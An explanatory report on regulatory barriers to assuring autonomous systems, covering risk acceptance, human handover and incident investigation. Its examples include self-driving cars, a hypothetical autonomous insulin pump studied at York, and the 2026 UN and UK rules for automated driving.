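# Critical barriers to the assurance and regulation of autonomous systems: risk acceptance, handover and incident investigation

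## What are the critical barriers to assuring and regulating autonomous systems?

A critical barrier to assurance and regulation is an unsolved problem that can keep a safe autonomous system out of use or allow an unsafe one into use. The term comes from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a research programme at the University of York in England, which published a list of fourteen such problems in July 2018. Three of them depend on people as much as on machines: accepting the risk that remains after all precautions, handing control from a machine to a human operator, and finding out why something went wrong. Most of the evidence on these three comes from self-driving cars, but the same problems occur with ships, drones and medical devices.

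### Autonomy, assurance and residual risk

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions in a changing environment without a person directing each one. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Body of Knowledge definitions* counts a system as autonomous if it makes decisions that a person would otherwise have made and that need some understanding of the situation, such as stopping at a red light or telling a person from a lamp-post. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is automatic, not autonomous. The programme conceded that the boundary is blurry, but expected the word "autonomous" to fit best where the environment is open, the range of possible choices is very large, and the system has to act on uncertain information about its situation.

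That openness makes safety hard to demonstrate. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), an article from the same university, uses the example of a drive from York to London. A human driver with only that goal fills in the details on the way. The developers of an autonomous car have to transfer all those small decisions to a computer, starting from a goal that nobody has fully spelled out.

Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers usually set out the justification in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a template. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life.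 Two claims support it, one about safety inside the system's operating limits and one about safety outside them. To support the claim about safety inside the limits, developers have to show that they have found the hazardous scenarios and dealt with each. The argument continues down through the design until every branch ends in evidence, such as a test result or an analysis.

A system's operating limits, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the conditions it is designed for, such as roads, weather and speed. A car built only for motorways leaves its limits when an accident closes the lanes and traffic moves onto a minor road, and the car has to detect this. Detection is never perfect, so developers add margins. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h has its limit set at 12 km/h.

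However good the safety case, some risk stays. The York definitions give risk as the product of severity and probability, so that

risk = severity of the harm × probability of the harm.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safety measures are in place. Someone with the authority to do so must then accept or refuse it. The calculated level of risk is not enough to settle that decision, because a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor injury can have the same value, and people may well tolerate one and not the other.

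### When must a person be ready to take over?

A six-level scale from SAE International, an association of engineers, is the usual way to describe how human and machine divide the driving of a road vehicle. SAE's standard for the scale, J3016, is technically equivalent to ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

| Level | Name | What the system does while engaged | Must a person be ready to take over? |
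|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | The person drives throughout |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Yes, at every moment |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Yes, at every moment |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, within its operating limits | Yes, when the system requests it or plainly fails |
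| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, within its operating limits | No |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives, without such limits | No |

Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS), meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. A Level 4 system that cannot continue driving brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself, which is a stable state, usually a stop in a safe place. At Level 3, the person in the driving seat is responsible for doing this, and if they do not respond, the car may be able only to stop in its lane.

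The person's task does not get steadily easier as the level of automation rises. At Levels 1 and 2, the person is the driver and must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 user may stop watching but must resume driving when asked, which no Level 4 car requires. The levels describe the role the design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver under the standard.

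People outside engineering often misread the J3016 scale. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that it remains the prevalent scheme and that its middle levels cause the most confusion. They cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Specialists also use the names of systems inconsistently. Kim and colleagues place lane keeping assistance at Level 1, while the standard excludes at least some systems of that name because they intervene only briefly. Euro NCAP, which runs Europe's consumer crash tests, uses a simpler split into assisted, automated and autonomous driving. J3016 discourages the word "autonomous" for vehicles, which is why road regulators tend to write "automated" where the York researchers, who also work on ships and robots, write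 "autonomous".

### The York list

In 2016, a review for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, named assurance and regulation among the biggest obstacles to gaining the benefits of robots and autonomous systems. The foundation and the University of York responded with a £12 million programme, which they officially launched on 5 July 2018.

The programme defined a critical barrier as a problem that someone must solve, for a particular system or domain, in order to avoid one or more bad outcomes. The University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* gives five:

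- A safe system cannot go into use, and its benefits are lost.
- An unsafe system goes into use, for lack of clear evidence about its safety.
- Safe technology spreads slowly.
- A particular domain makes little progress in adoption.
- Accidents and incidents reach a level that leads to a backlash.

Three of these outcomes are forms of delay and one is the release of something dangerous. A dangerous release can also cause delay, because crashes by a badly assured system can create a public backlash against a well assured one. A regulator therefore cannot overcome a barrier by refusing or granting every application. The programme expected both errors under existing rules. Some systems would fail to get approval because nobody had solved the relevant problem. Others would be approved without an agreed way to assess them, because the rules gave no grounds for rejection.

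The fourteen barriers are these:

| Barrier | The problem in brief |
|---|---|
| Adaptation | Staying safe while behaviour changes in use, for example through learning |
| Bounding behaviour | Finding the operating limits and making a safe transition before reaching them |
| Cross-domain usage | Judging whether what works in a factory will do for a hospital |
| Explanations | Which decisions to explain to users or regulators, and how |
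| Handover | Passing control to an operator who is ready for it |
| Human-robot interaction | Preventing injury where people and powerful machines touch |
| Incident and accident investigation | Getting investigators the information they need |
| Monitoring | Keeping human supervisors attentive |
| Risk acceptance | Estimating, communicating and accepting risk |
| Role of simulation | When simulated tests are evidence enough |
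| Systems of systems | Safe interaction between systems that are each safe alone |
| Training and testing AI | Whether the data cover the environment well enough |
| Validation | Checking that the specification is right |
| Verification | Checking that the system meets its specification |

The items on the list overlap. The monitoring and handover problems are linked because an operator who has stopped paying attention is not ready to take over. Reaching an operating limit is also a common reason for a handover. Simulation has its own entry and appears again under validation. The list has no ranking and no count of the systems that each barrier blocked or let through, so it is best read as a research agenda. Showing that a given barrier has slowed adoption would require separate evidence.

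### Three questions, before, during and after use

Autonomous systems are likely to change the balance of risk and benefit in many fields, and autonomy, particularly some aspects of AI, makes estimates of risk even more uncertain. On risk acceptance, the programme therefore asked how risk could be "estimated, communicated and accepted by both the regulatory community and the public". The public's acceptance matters because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, the occupants of an autonomous car and other road users bear its risk, while automotive engineers judge whether that risk is acceptable.

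The problem with handover was how to ensure and assure that human operators have enough situation awareness to take control safely and do the job well. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A designer ensures a safe handover by building a system in which it works, and assures it by producing evidence that it works. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that can navigate by itself as long as the channel is wide enough. In a seaway of varying width, the system may hand control to the crew repeatedly. It can keep control in a channel too narrow for it to navigate safely, or hand over in a wide one when the crew are not in a position to take control. They also list operators losing their skills through lack of practice, operators misreading a safe manoeuvre and overriding it, and doubt about whether the operator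 or the system is in control at a given moment.

For the investigation barrier, the programme asked what information investigators need after an accident or a potentially harmful incident, and how regulation can ensure they get it. Under the York definitions, an accident leads to harm, while an incident significantly reduces the safety margin without leading to an accident. The programme added that investigators may need data from systems not directly involved in the event. For example, a passing car could hold the only clear recording of a collision between two others.

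Risk acceptance, handover and incident investigation belong together because they arise at successive stages of a system's life. Risk is accepted before use, handover problems arise during use, and investigation follows a failure. The three also depend on one another. Whoever accepts the risk of a Level 3 car relies on an estimate of how well drivers take over. Investigators later learn whether that estimate was accurate, and their findings can reopen the original decision. Testing the machine alone will not resolve any of the three, because each also depends on what an approving body, an operator or an investigator can know and do.

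### What became of the list

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme gathered its guidance in an online Body of Knowledge, arranged by the objectives that a developer or regulator has to meet. Many of the fourteen barriers have a counterpart there. For example, simulation and monitoring have their own entries, and *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* identifies handover as a particular concern.

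The three barriers have received very different amounts of practical guidance. The index of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Body of Knowledge* lists eight pieces on human/machine interaction, from fields as different as social care and aviation. One came from SafeSCAD, a project that built a neural network to predict how drivers behave when they have to take over. The index lists nothing for risk acceptance or investigation, though both topics have entries. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *4.2 Risk acceptance* offers two sentences of guidance, which say that some regulators have clear criteria, such as reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, and that elsewhere a more ad hoc justification may be necessary. Its *4.4 Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents* has "To be determined" in the space for practical guidance. This shows that the people who named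 the barrier had not filled in the entry, but it is weak evidence about the state of knowledge in general, since other bodies have investigated accidents for decades.

The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* reports that the programme, which ended in 2023, published 169 peer-reviewed papers and funded 26 demonstrator projects, which tried out assurance methods on real applications. The projects ranged from drones that inspect mines to an autonomous infusion pump for hospitals. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 of them and found that only one, on AI in the Welsh Ambulance Service, had used a method for studying the wider system of people, tasks and organisations around the technology. This is a gap for handover and incident investigation, which both depend heavily on that wider system.

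The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million partnership between the same two funders, now hosts the Body of Knowledge in an archive of legacy work. The partnership started in January 2024, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page gives 2028 as the project's end date. The University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024) lists the centre's research priorities as assurance after deployment, human-centric autonomy and informed governance. These correspond loosely to investigation, handover and risk acceptance, although the centre did not present them that way.

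The centre's safety case method, which Hawkins and colleagues first issued in 2022 and updated in July 2026, covers handover at some length. Developers have to map the ways a system can cross its operating limits or give up control, and identify which of those transitions could be unsafe. The other two barriers, risk acceptance and incident investigation, are mostly outside the method's scope. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and they leave out safety work after deployment. Developers who follow every step still need someone else to decide how much residual risk is acceptable, and a separate arrangement for learning from incidents.

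## What do the three barriers look like in one machine, an autonomous insulin pump?

Between 2018 and 2022, a project in the York programme studied risk acceptance, handover and incident investigation together, using a hypothetical infusion pump that would set the dose of insulin for an intensive care patient by itself. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the team wrote four scenarios with different degrees of automation and used them to ask people about risk, handover and the investigation of adverse events. The team's 2019 paper for the European Safety and Reliability Conference, *Critical Barriers to Safety Assurance and Regulation of Autonomous Medical Systems*, took its title from the York list.

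The partners were clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital, the safety consultancy Human Reliability Associates, and NHS Digital, then the health service's IT body. They chose infusions because hospitals so often get them wrong. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of up to 237 million medication errors a year in England, causing more than 700 deaths, and describes intravenous drugs as particularly prone to error.

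### One patient, three versions of the pump

The imagined patient is 68, has type 2 diabetes, and is in intensive care with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) after pneumonia. The patient needs fast-acting insulin through a vein to control blood sugar. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways of giving the insulin.

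| Task | Manual | Automated | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking patient, nurse, prescription and syringe | Nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand | Barcodes | Barcodes |
| Setting up | Nurse enters the programme and limits, then presses start | Pump programmes itself, selects limits and starts with no final human confirmation | As in the automated version |
| Choosing the dosing protocol | Nurse follows the clinical protocol | Pump follows a pre-programmed protocol | Pump selects the best-fitting protocol and adapts it to the patient |
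| Adjusting the dose | Nurse reviews blood sugar tests and changes the rate | Pump calls the nurse if known factors, such as steroids, make the protocol likely to fail | Pump changes the rate from continuous readings, ahead of expected swings, within set limits |

Sujan, Furniss and colleagues also drew up a scale for pumps, from 0 to 5, by analogy with the SAE levels for cars. They put existing "smart" pumps, which can check the drug and the patient's identity, at Level 2 and the autonomous version at Level 5. The analogy is loose, because the autonomous pump works within programmed limits and alerts a nurse when it cannot control the patient's blood sugar, which is closer to Level 3 on the SAE scale.

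Setting the limits also involves accepting risk, because someone has to choose the highest rate at which the pump may give insulin without calling a nurse. Lowering that rate reduces the risk of an overdose but means more calls. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a panel of North American pharmacists and informatics specialists on the pumps that hospitals use now. Hospitals often set wide limits to reduce alarms, and the panel named insulin among the drugs for which the extremes of the range could severely harm some patients. A decision about residual risk can therefore look like a routine setting in a drug library.

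### What 26 people thought of it

For the interview study, the team spoke to 26 people between May and November 2019: four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people from regulation and standards. The patients and staff all came from one English hospital. Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes and used the insulin scenario as its example.

On safety assurance, the developers and regulators mostly wanted to keep what they had. They thought existing practice for medical devices, such as independent review and a safety argument, was a good starting point. One participant guessed that about 80% of it would carry over to AI and that perhaps 20% would need new standards. Much of the remainder concerned learning, because a pump that revises its own dosing after approval is no longer quite the pump that the regulator assessed. Participants discussed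 two ways round this:

- The manufacturer locks the algorithm, trains a separate copy on operating data, and releases the new version after testing. The drawback is that a fault found in use stays there until the next release.
- The manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance on a range of minor changes that need no fresh approval, and on a process for making them.

Either way, the manufacturer needs data from hospitals, and participants described contact between the two as sporadic. One developer asked who would pay to collect the data.

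Risk acceptance looked quite different for patients. One patient thought many people would accept the pump because the NHS had told them it was all right. Such trust in an institution is little evidence of whether patients would accept a stated chance of harm.

Clinicians were more concerned with control. They wanted manual overrides, and alerts to keep them aware of what the pump was doing. They also expected skills to fade, leaving staff less able to take over when the pump failed. One worried that colleagues would glance at a working pump and assume all was well. An intensive care nurse doubted that automation would save much time, because adjusting a pump takes seconds and nurses do it while assessing the patient anyway. If that is right, automating the adjustment would save little work and remove one chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

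Several participants expected the pump to help investigators. It could log every reading and action, so they would depend less on memory and incomplete notes. Nobody disputed this, but participants worried about how an investigator would use the log. A member of staff and a developer both expected the clinician to be held responsible, and the developer thought this would happen almost by default. One nurse imagined explaining a patient's death to a coroner and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?"

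Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, explain why such blame could be unfair. Philosophers commonly hold a person morally responsible for a decision only if the person had control over it and understood it well enough. They apply this to AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. A doctor makes the final choice but has no control over how the software reaches its advice, and often cannot find out how it did. The doctor can either form an independent opinion every time, in which case the software adds little, or follow the advice blindly. The autonomous pump would take away even the nurse's final choice over each dose, so the case for blaming the nurse is weaker still. Habli and colleagues consider only moral responsibility, not legal liability.

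Participants also wanted AI experts and manufacturers involved in investigations. But they recognised that a manufacturer might drag out the inquiry to protect its reputation, or withhold training data because of its commercial value.

The study identifies people's worries about autonomous pumps, but not how often the problems they fear would occur. Nobody interviewed had used such a pump, so the answers cannot show whether it would reduce errors, how often a nurse would miss a failure, or how quickly anyone would take over. Driving researchers have at least measured takeover times for cars. Four patients cannot represent patients in general, and all 26 interviewees came from the UK and spoke before the pandemic. The themes also followed the interview guide. People talked about incident investigation because the researchers asked about it, so their comments are not evidence that they would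 have ranked it among the main obstacles.

### Three ways of looking for trouble

Alongside the interviews, the team analysed how infusions work on a real ward. The first of its methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), maps a system's functions, how each varies on an ordinary day, and how one variation affects the next. In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) mapped 38 functions through roughly monthly meetings and workshops with intensive care clinicians. They found that nurses sometimes give a drug before a doctor has written the prescription, because the patient cannot wait or the doctor is busy, and get the paperwork completed afterwards. A pump that could not start without an electronic prescription would prevent this. In the University of York's *Considering human-machine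 interaction*, the project advises allowing a manual override and having the system send the doctor reminders.

In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), an analyst goes through a list of the steps in a task and asks how a person could get each one wrong, for instance by leaving it out or by doing the right thing to the wrong object. The team applied SHERPA to the current infusion process with help from an anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist. In the manual scenario, "right action, wrong object" would cover a nurse who loads the correct syringe into the wrong pump, which is easy to imagine when a patient has six to twelve infusions running. Barcodes address some of these slips. An analyst who looks only for departures from procedure would also count the early dose as an error. Furniss and colleagues deliberately suspended that judgement because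 the early dose may be what the patient needs.

NHS Digital's SMART approach was the third method on the project's list. Analysts often draw this kind of hazard analysis as a bow-tie, with the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They mark the safeguards that should block each path. For the insulin pump, the event in the middle could be "too much insulin for the patient's needs". One cause, which a hospital educator raised in the interviews, is that staff may stop feeding a patient who vomits. The pump's hard limit on the infusion rate is a safeguard on the left side. The consequence on the right is dangerously low blood sugar, and the alarm and the nurse are safeguards against it. The diagram makes it easy to see when two safeguards depend on the same thing. For example, if the blood sugar sensor reads too high, the pump gives too much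 insulin and the alarm stays silent.

### One handover, step by step

Sujan, Furniss and colleagues divide handover into four questions: when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over, and how. Their example is a patient whose blood sugar stops responding to insulin. Designers also need to decide what the pump should do if nobody takes over.

The figures in this paragraph are invented. The target for blood sugar is 6 to 10 millimoles per litre, and the pump may give at most 6 units of insulin an hour. At 14:00 the reading is 15, and the pump raises the rate from 3 units to 4. At 14:30 the reading is 16, and the pump raises the rate to 5. The pump projects that the rate will reach the limit at 15:00 with blood sugar still far above target.

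The pump could call the nurse at 15:00, when it reaches its limit, or at 14:30, when it first predicts that it will. The early call gives the nurse half an hour to prepare, but it also produces false alarms, because some patients would have responded by 15:00 without help. Intensive care already has too many of these. Mamdani and colleagues cite a study that counted an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. Infusion pumps caused 9.6% of them, or about one every 14 minutes for each patient, and only 7.6% of pump alarms pointed to a real problem. The hospital educator raised the opposite risk, that the pump waits too long. If the regime goes up to 4 and blood sugar is still 25 after a quarter of an hour, does the pump go to 6, 8 or 12 before it reports that something is wrong?

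The obvious person for the pump to call is the nurse at the bedside, since there is generally one nurse per patient and that nurse knows the case. Furniss and colleagues show why that nurse may be away. Hospital policies require nurses to stay with their patient, but also to leave to double-check a colleague's infusion. Nurses also take breaks, while a neighbouring or floating nurse covers for them. A pump that always calls the assigned nurse will therefore sometimes call someone who isn't there. And if the patient needs more insulin than the prescription allows, the nurse will have to find a doctor.

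With only an alarm, the nurse knows that something is wrong but has to work out the rest. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues suggest that the pump also show why it raised the alert, its dosing history and its projection. In the invented case, the screen might show the two readings, the three rates and the expected position at 15:00. The nurse then has to check for things the pump may have no data on, such as a new steroid, a change of feed, or a blocked line that keeps insulin from reaching the patient.

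An audible alarm reaches whoever is near the bed, and a text message reaches a doctor elsewhere. An alert on the electronic record reaches people later but leaves a trace. The worked example in the 2020 paper uses both the alarm and the record alert. The trace matters to the nurse who feared the coroner because it could show whether the pump had raised an alarm.

**If nobody answers.** The pump needs one rule for calling someone else and another for the insulin in the meantime. Mamdani and colleagues cite a study of pump data in which 8% of alarms took more than four minutes to resolve. If the pump called a second person after four minutes, roughly one alarm in twelve would reach that person. Meanwhile, the pump could keep raising the insulin dose, hold it, or stop. None of these is as plainly safe as parking a car. Raising the dose without knowing why the patient is not responding to it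 risks a dangerous fall in blood sugar once the cause goes away, and stopping lets blood sugar climb. Holding the last rate for a short time while the pump calls for help looks like the least bad choice, provided the sensor is working. Stopping noradrenaline, which keeps up blood pressure, could kill the patient in minutes. The pump's minimal risk condition therefore depends on the drug in the syringe, and clinicians would have to define it before anyone switched the pump on.

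### What has changed since the project

The fully autonomous pump is still hypothetical. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) found no healthcare system operating autonomously and making informed decisions in complex environments. In March 2026, Mamdani and colleagues knew of no AI algorithm in any smart pump. One reason is that such a pump would need the patient's test results and other prescriptions, and by 2021 only 9% to 15% of US hospitals had linked their pumps to electronic records. Outside hospital, many people with type 1 diabetes wear pumps that adjust insulin using a glucose sensor, but unlike a sedated patient in intensive care, they are usually awake and can notice trouble themselves.

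The rules have moved towards what the interviewees asked for, at different speeds. In December 2022, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan of future changes together with a device, so the manufacturer needs no new application for each change in the plan. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices two years later. Such a plan is close to the agreed range of changes that participants described in 2019.

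In the UK, the question is partly whether anyone applies the existing standards. HSSIB, which investigates safety in England's health service, found that NHS Digital had extended its clinical risk standards to medical devices in 2018 and thought them appropriate for smart pumps. But NHS Digital did not see it as its job to ensure that manufacturers were trained in clinical risk management. Sujan, White and colleagues had the same doubt about developers who come from AI with little experience of health technology. The trade association ABHI, responding to a call for evidence from the UK's medical device regulator, complained of uncertainty and wrote that the regulator needed more workforce capacity. ABHI represents companies that want approvals, but the problem it describes is a critical barrier in the York sense.

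Utah has tried another approach, letting an AI system treat patients under supervision that loosens in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 5 October that the state had allowed Nolla Health to have its AI issue first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists two other new pilots, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

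If physicians found no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. This may be good enough for skin creams, but it would be far too high for insulin in intensive care, where a single wrong dose can kill.

The pilot also avoids most of the handover problem, because a physician who disagrees with an acne prescription usually has days to correct it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is more explicit about blame than anything the Derby nurses had to rely on. It runs for twelve months from launch and relaxes specified rules for Nolla, but says that this is not an endorsement by the state. Patients physically harmed by using the AI can still seek remedies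 from the company under any law that the agreement does not waive.

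## How much residual risk is acceptable, and who decides?

A large fleet of driverless taxis will sooner or later hurt someone, so whoever allows it onto the road needs a rule for how much risk is acceptable, which engineers call an acceptance criterion. Requiring the fleet to be "safe" is not enough, because in ordinary speech the word can mean free from all danger, while engineers usually mean only that the remaining risk is tolerable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a regulation using the ordinary meaning could keep automated vehicles off the road entirely. A developer can often lower the risk a little more by making the car drive more cautiously, but at some point the car stops being useful as transport.

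### Five criteria and one imaginary fleet

Suppose 10,000 robotaxis drive 1 billion miles a year in a region of 5 million people and kill 7 people a year in crashes. Average human drivers would kill 10 over the same distance on the same roads, and drivers who were always sober, attentive and law-abiding would kill 5. These figures are invented, and a real regulator would not know them before the fleet launched, but they show that the main criteria for acceptable risk can give different answers.

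| Criterion | Test | Verdict on the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Would any further precaution cost grossly more than it is worth? | Fails if a worthwhile precaution is missing |
| At least as safe as what exists | Is the fleet no more dangerous, mile for mile, than present traffic? | Passes, 7 deaths against 10 |
| Positive risk balance | Do fewer people die with the fleet than without it? | Depends on which journeys it replaces |
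| Absence of unreasonable risk | Is the remaining risk one that society finds acceptable? | Depends on the definition of "unreasonable" |
| Careful and competent driver | Is the fleet at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver? | Fails, 7 deaths against 5 |

The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British health and safety law. An operator has to keep adding precautions until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set guideline limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.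 A risk between those limits is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

The imaginary fleet kills 7 people a year out of 5 million, so the average resident's annual risk is about 1 in 714,000, which is between the limits. Suppose an extra sensor would prevent one of those deaths each year and cost £3 million a year across the fleet. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor costs one and a half times the value of its benefit. Few people would call that grossly disproportionate, so the operator should fit the sensor.

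French railway engineers developed the rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving asked in 2017 for a positive balance of risks, meaning less harm with the technology than without it. The two rules agree if every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by an average motorist. But suppose a fleet kills 7 people over a distance in which human drivers would have killed 10, and half its miles replace train journeys on which nobody would have died. Without the fleet, human drivers would have killed 5 people over the other half, so the fleet causes 2 additional deaths even though it is safer per mile than human drivers.

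"Absence of unreasonable risk" is the usual phrase in vehicle engineering. ISO 26262, a standard on faults in vehicle electronics, leaves the meaning of "unreasonable" to society's moral standards, so the death toll alone doesn't determine whether the fleet passes. More specific definitions appear in UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles. As Nolte and colleagues point out, both define an unreasonable risk as one greater than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, though neither defines risk itself. The regulations' criterion is much the same as the careful and competent driver standard, and the fleet fails both.

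An official who compares the fleet with existing traffic would therefore accept it, while one who applies the careful and competent driver standard would refuse it. If the robotaxis would replace only average motorists, refusing them would lead to three more deaths a year until the developer improves the software. The argument for refusing anyway is that a careful driver would have prevented two of the fleet's seven deaths. Such crashes can produce the backlash that the York researchers feared, and a developer that already has permission to operate has less reason to improve the software quickly.

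The criteria can also conflict in the other direction. If the developer cuts deaths to four a year, the fleet meets the careful and competent driver standard, but under ALARP the operator would still have to fit the £3 million sensor if it would save another life each year. ALARP obliges developers to keep looking for worthwhile precautions even after a comparison with human drivers would let them stop.

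### The UN framework of June 2026

The careful and competent driver is becoming the international standard. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says took roughly ten years to develop. The forum voted on them twice because its members belong to two different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the parties to a 1958 agreement who took part in the first vote were unanimous. Parties to that agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one country can sell in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it. They were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

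The two votes had different legal effects. Under the 1958 agreement, the text is UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force. The treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the parties six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and take effect unless more than one-fifth of them do. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote. The regulation does not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it will not apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of roughly one month, which conflicts with the treaty notice.

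Under the 1998 agreement, the text is Global Technical Regulation 26. The vote established it, but it has no direct force in any country. A government that voted in favour has to put it through its own law-making process and may still decide not to adopt it. China told the UN working party in January that its national regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

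The framework requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It sets no maximum number of crashes per mile. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained at a UN session in March that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

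A safety management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to find and control risks. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says it must cover development, production, deployment and monitoring after deployment, and that it is subject to audit. An auditor might ask who in the company can halt a software release and what happens to a report of a near miss.

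The safety case concerns the vehicle and uses evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that their test methods are credible, since a simulator that leaves out glare or spray will make the software look better than it is. The vehicle must also store safety-relevant data.

Manufacturers have considerable freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver would do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft UN guidance under which manufacturers explain how they define and apply this concept, taking account of national differences. They may use a reference driver, a list of behaviours, or both, and the guidance favours none of these approaches. A company using a reference driver could run a computer model of an alert human through thousands of simulated near-crashes and check that its own system avoids at least as many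 crashes. If it used a list instead, it could test its system for each behaviour expected of a good driver, such as slowing beside parked vans that might hide a child.

This freedom suits a technology that is still changing, but it makes approvals harder to compare. Two manufacturers could satisfy the same authority with different imaginary drivers, and the result would depend heavily on how well the authority finds flaws in an argument. Under mutual recognition, other countries also depend on that skill. At the January meeting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to an authority that only receives an approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's representative answered that they would apply only to the authority granting it.

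### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain has set out the same standard in more detail. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles, which they will use when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Act gives the statement two aims:

- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- Road safety in Great Britain will be better because of these vehicles than it would otherwise be.

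A fleet can be safer than a careful driver without making the roads safer. Suppose the improved robotaxis, which meet that standard but still kill four people a year, take 70% of their miles from trains and 30% from average motorists. Those motorists would have killed three people a year over the same miles, so the robotaxis add one road death a year.

The draft statement appeared in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It contains ten principles for self-driving vehicles, here in shortened form:

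1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for all.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design.
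10. Take account of the territory in the design.

The explanation of the tenth principle comes closest to defining the careful and competent driver. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the traffic rules. The statement leaves some matters to other parts of the regulatory scheme, including handing control back to a person, cyber security and cooperation with accident investigators.

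Respondents to an earlier call for evidence suggested a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport decided against one for several reasons. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Human crash rates vary by type of road, and problems with data collection in some police forces make local comparisons unreliable. Casualty figures also become available only after vehicles have entered service, too late to help the official who must decide whether to authorise them.

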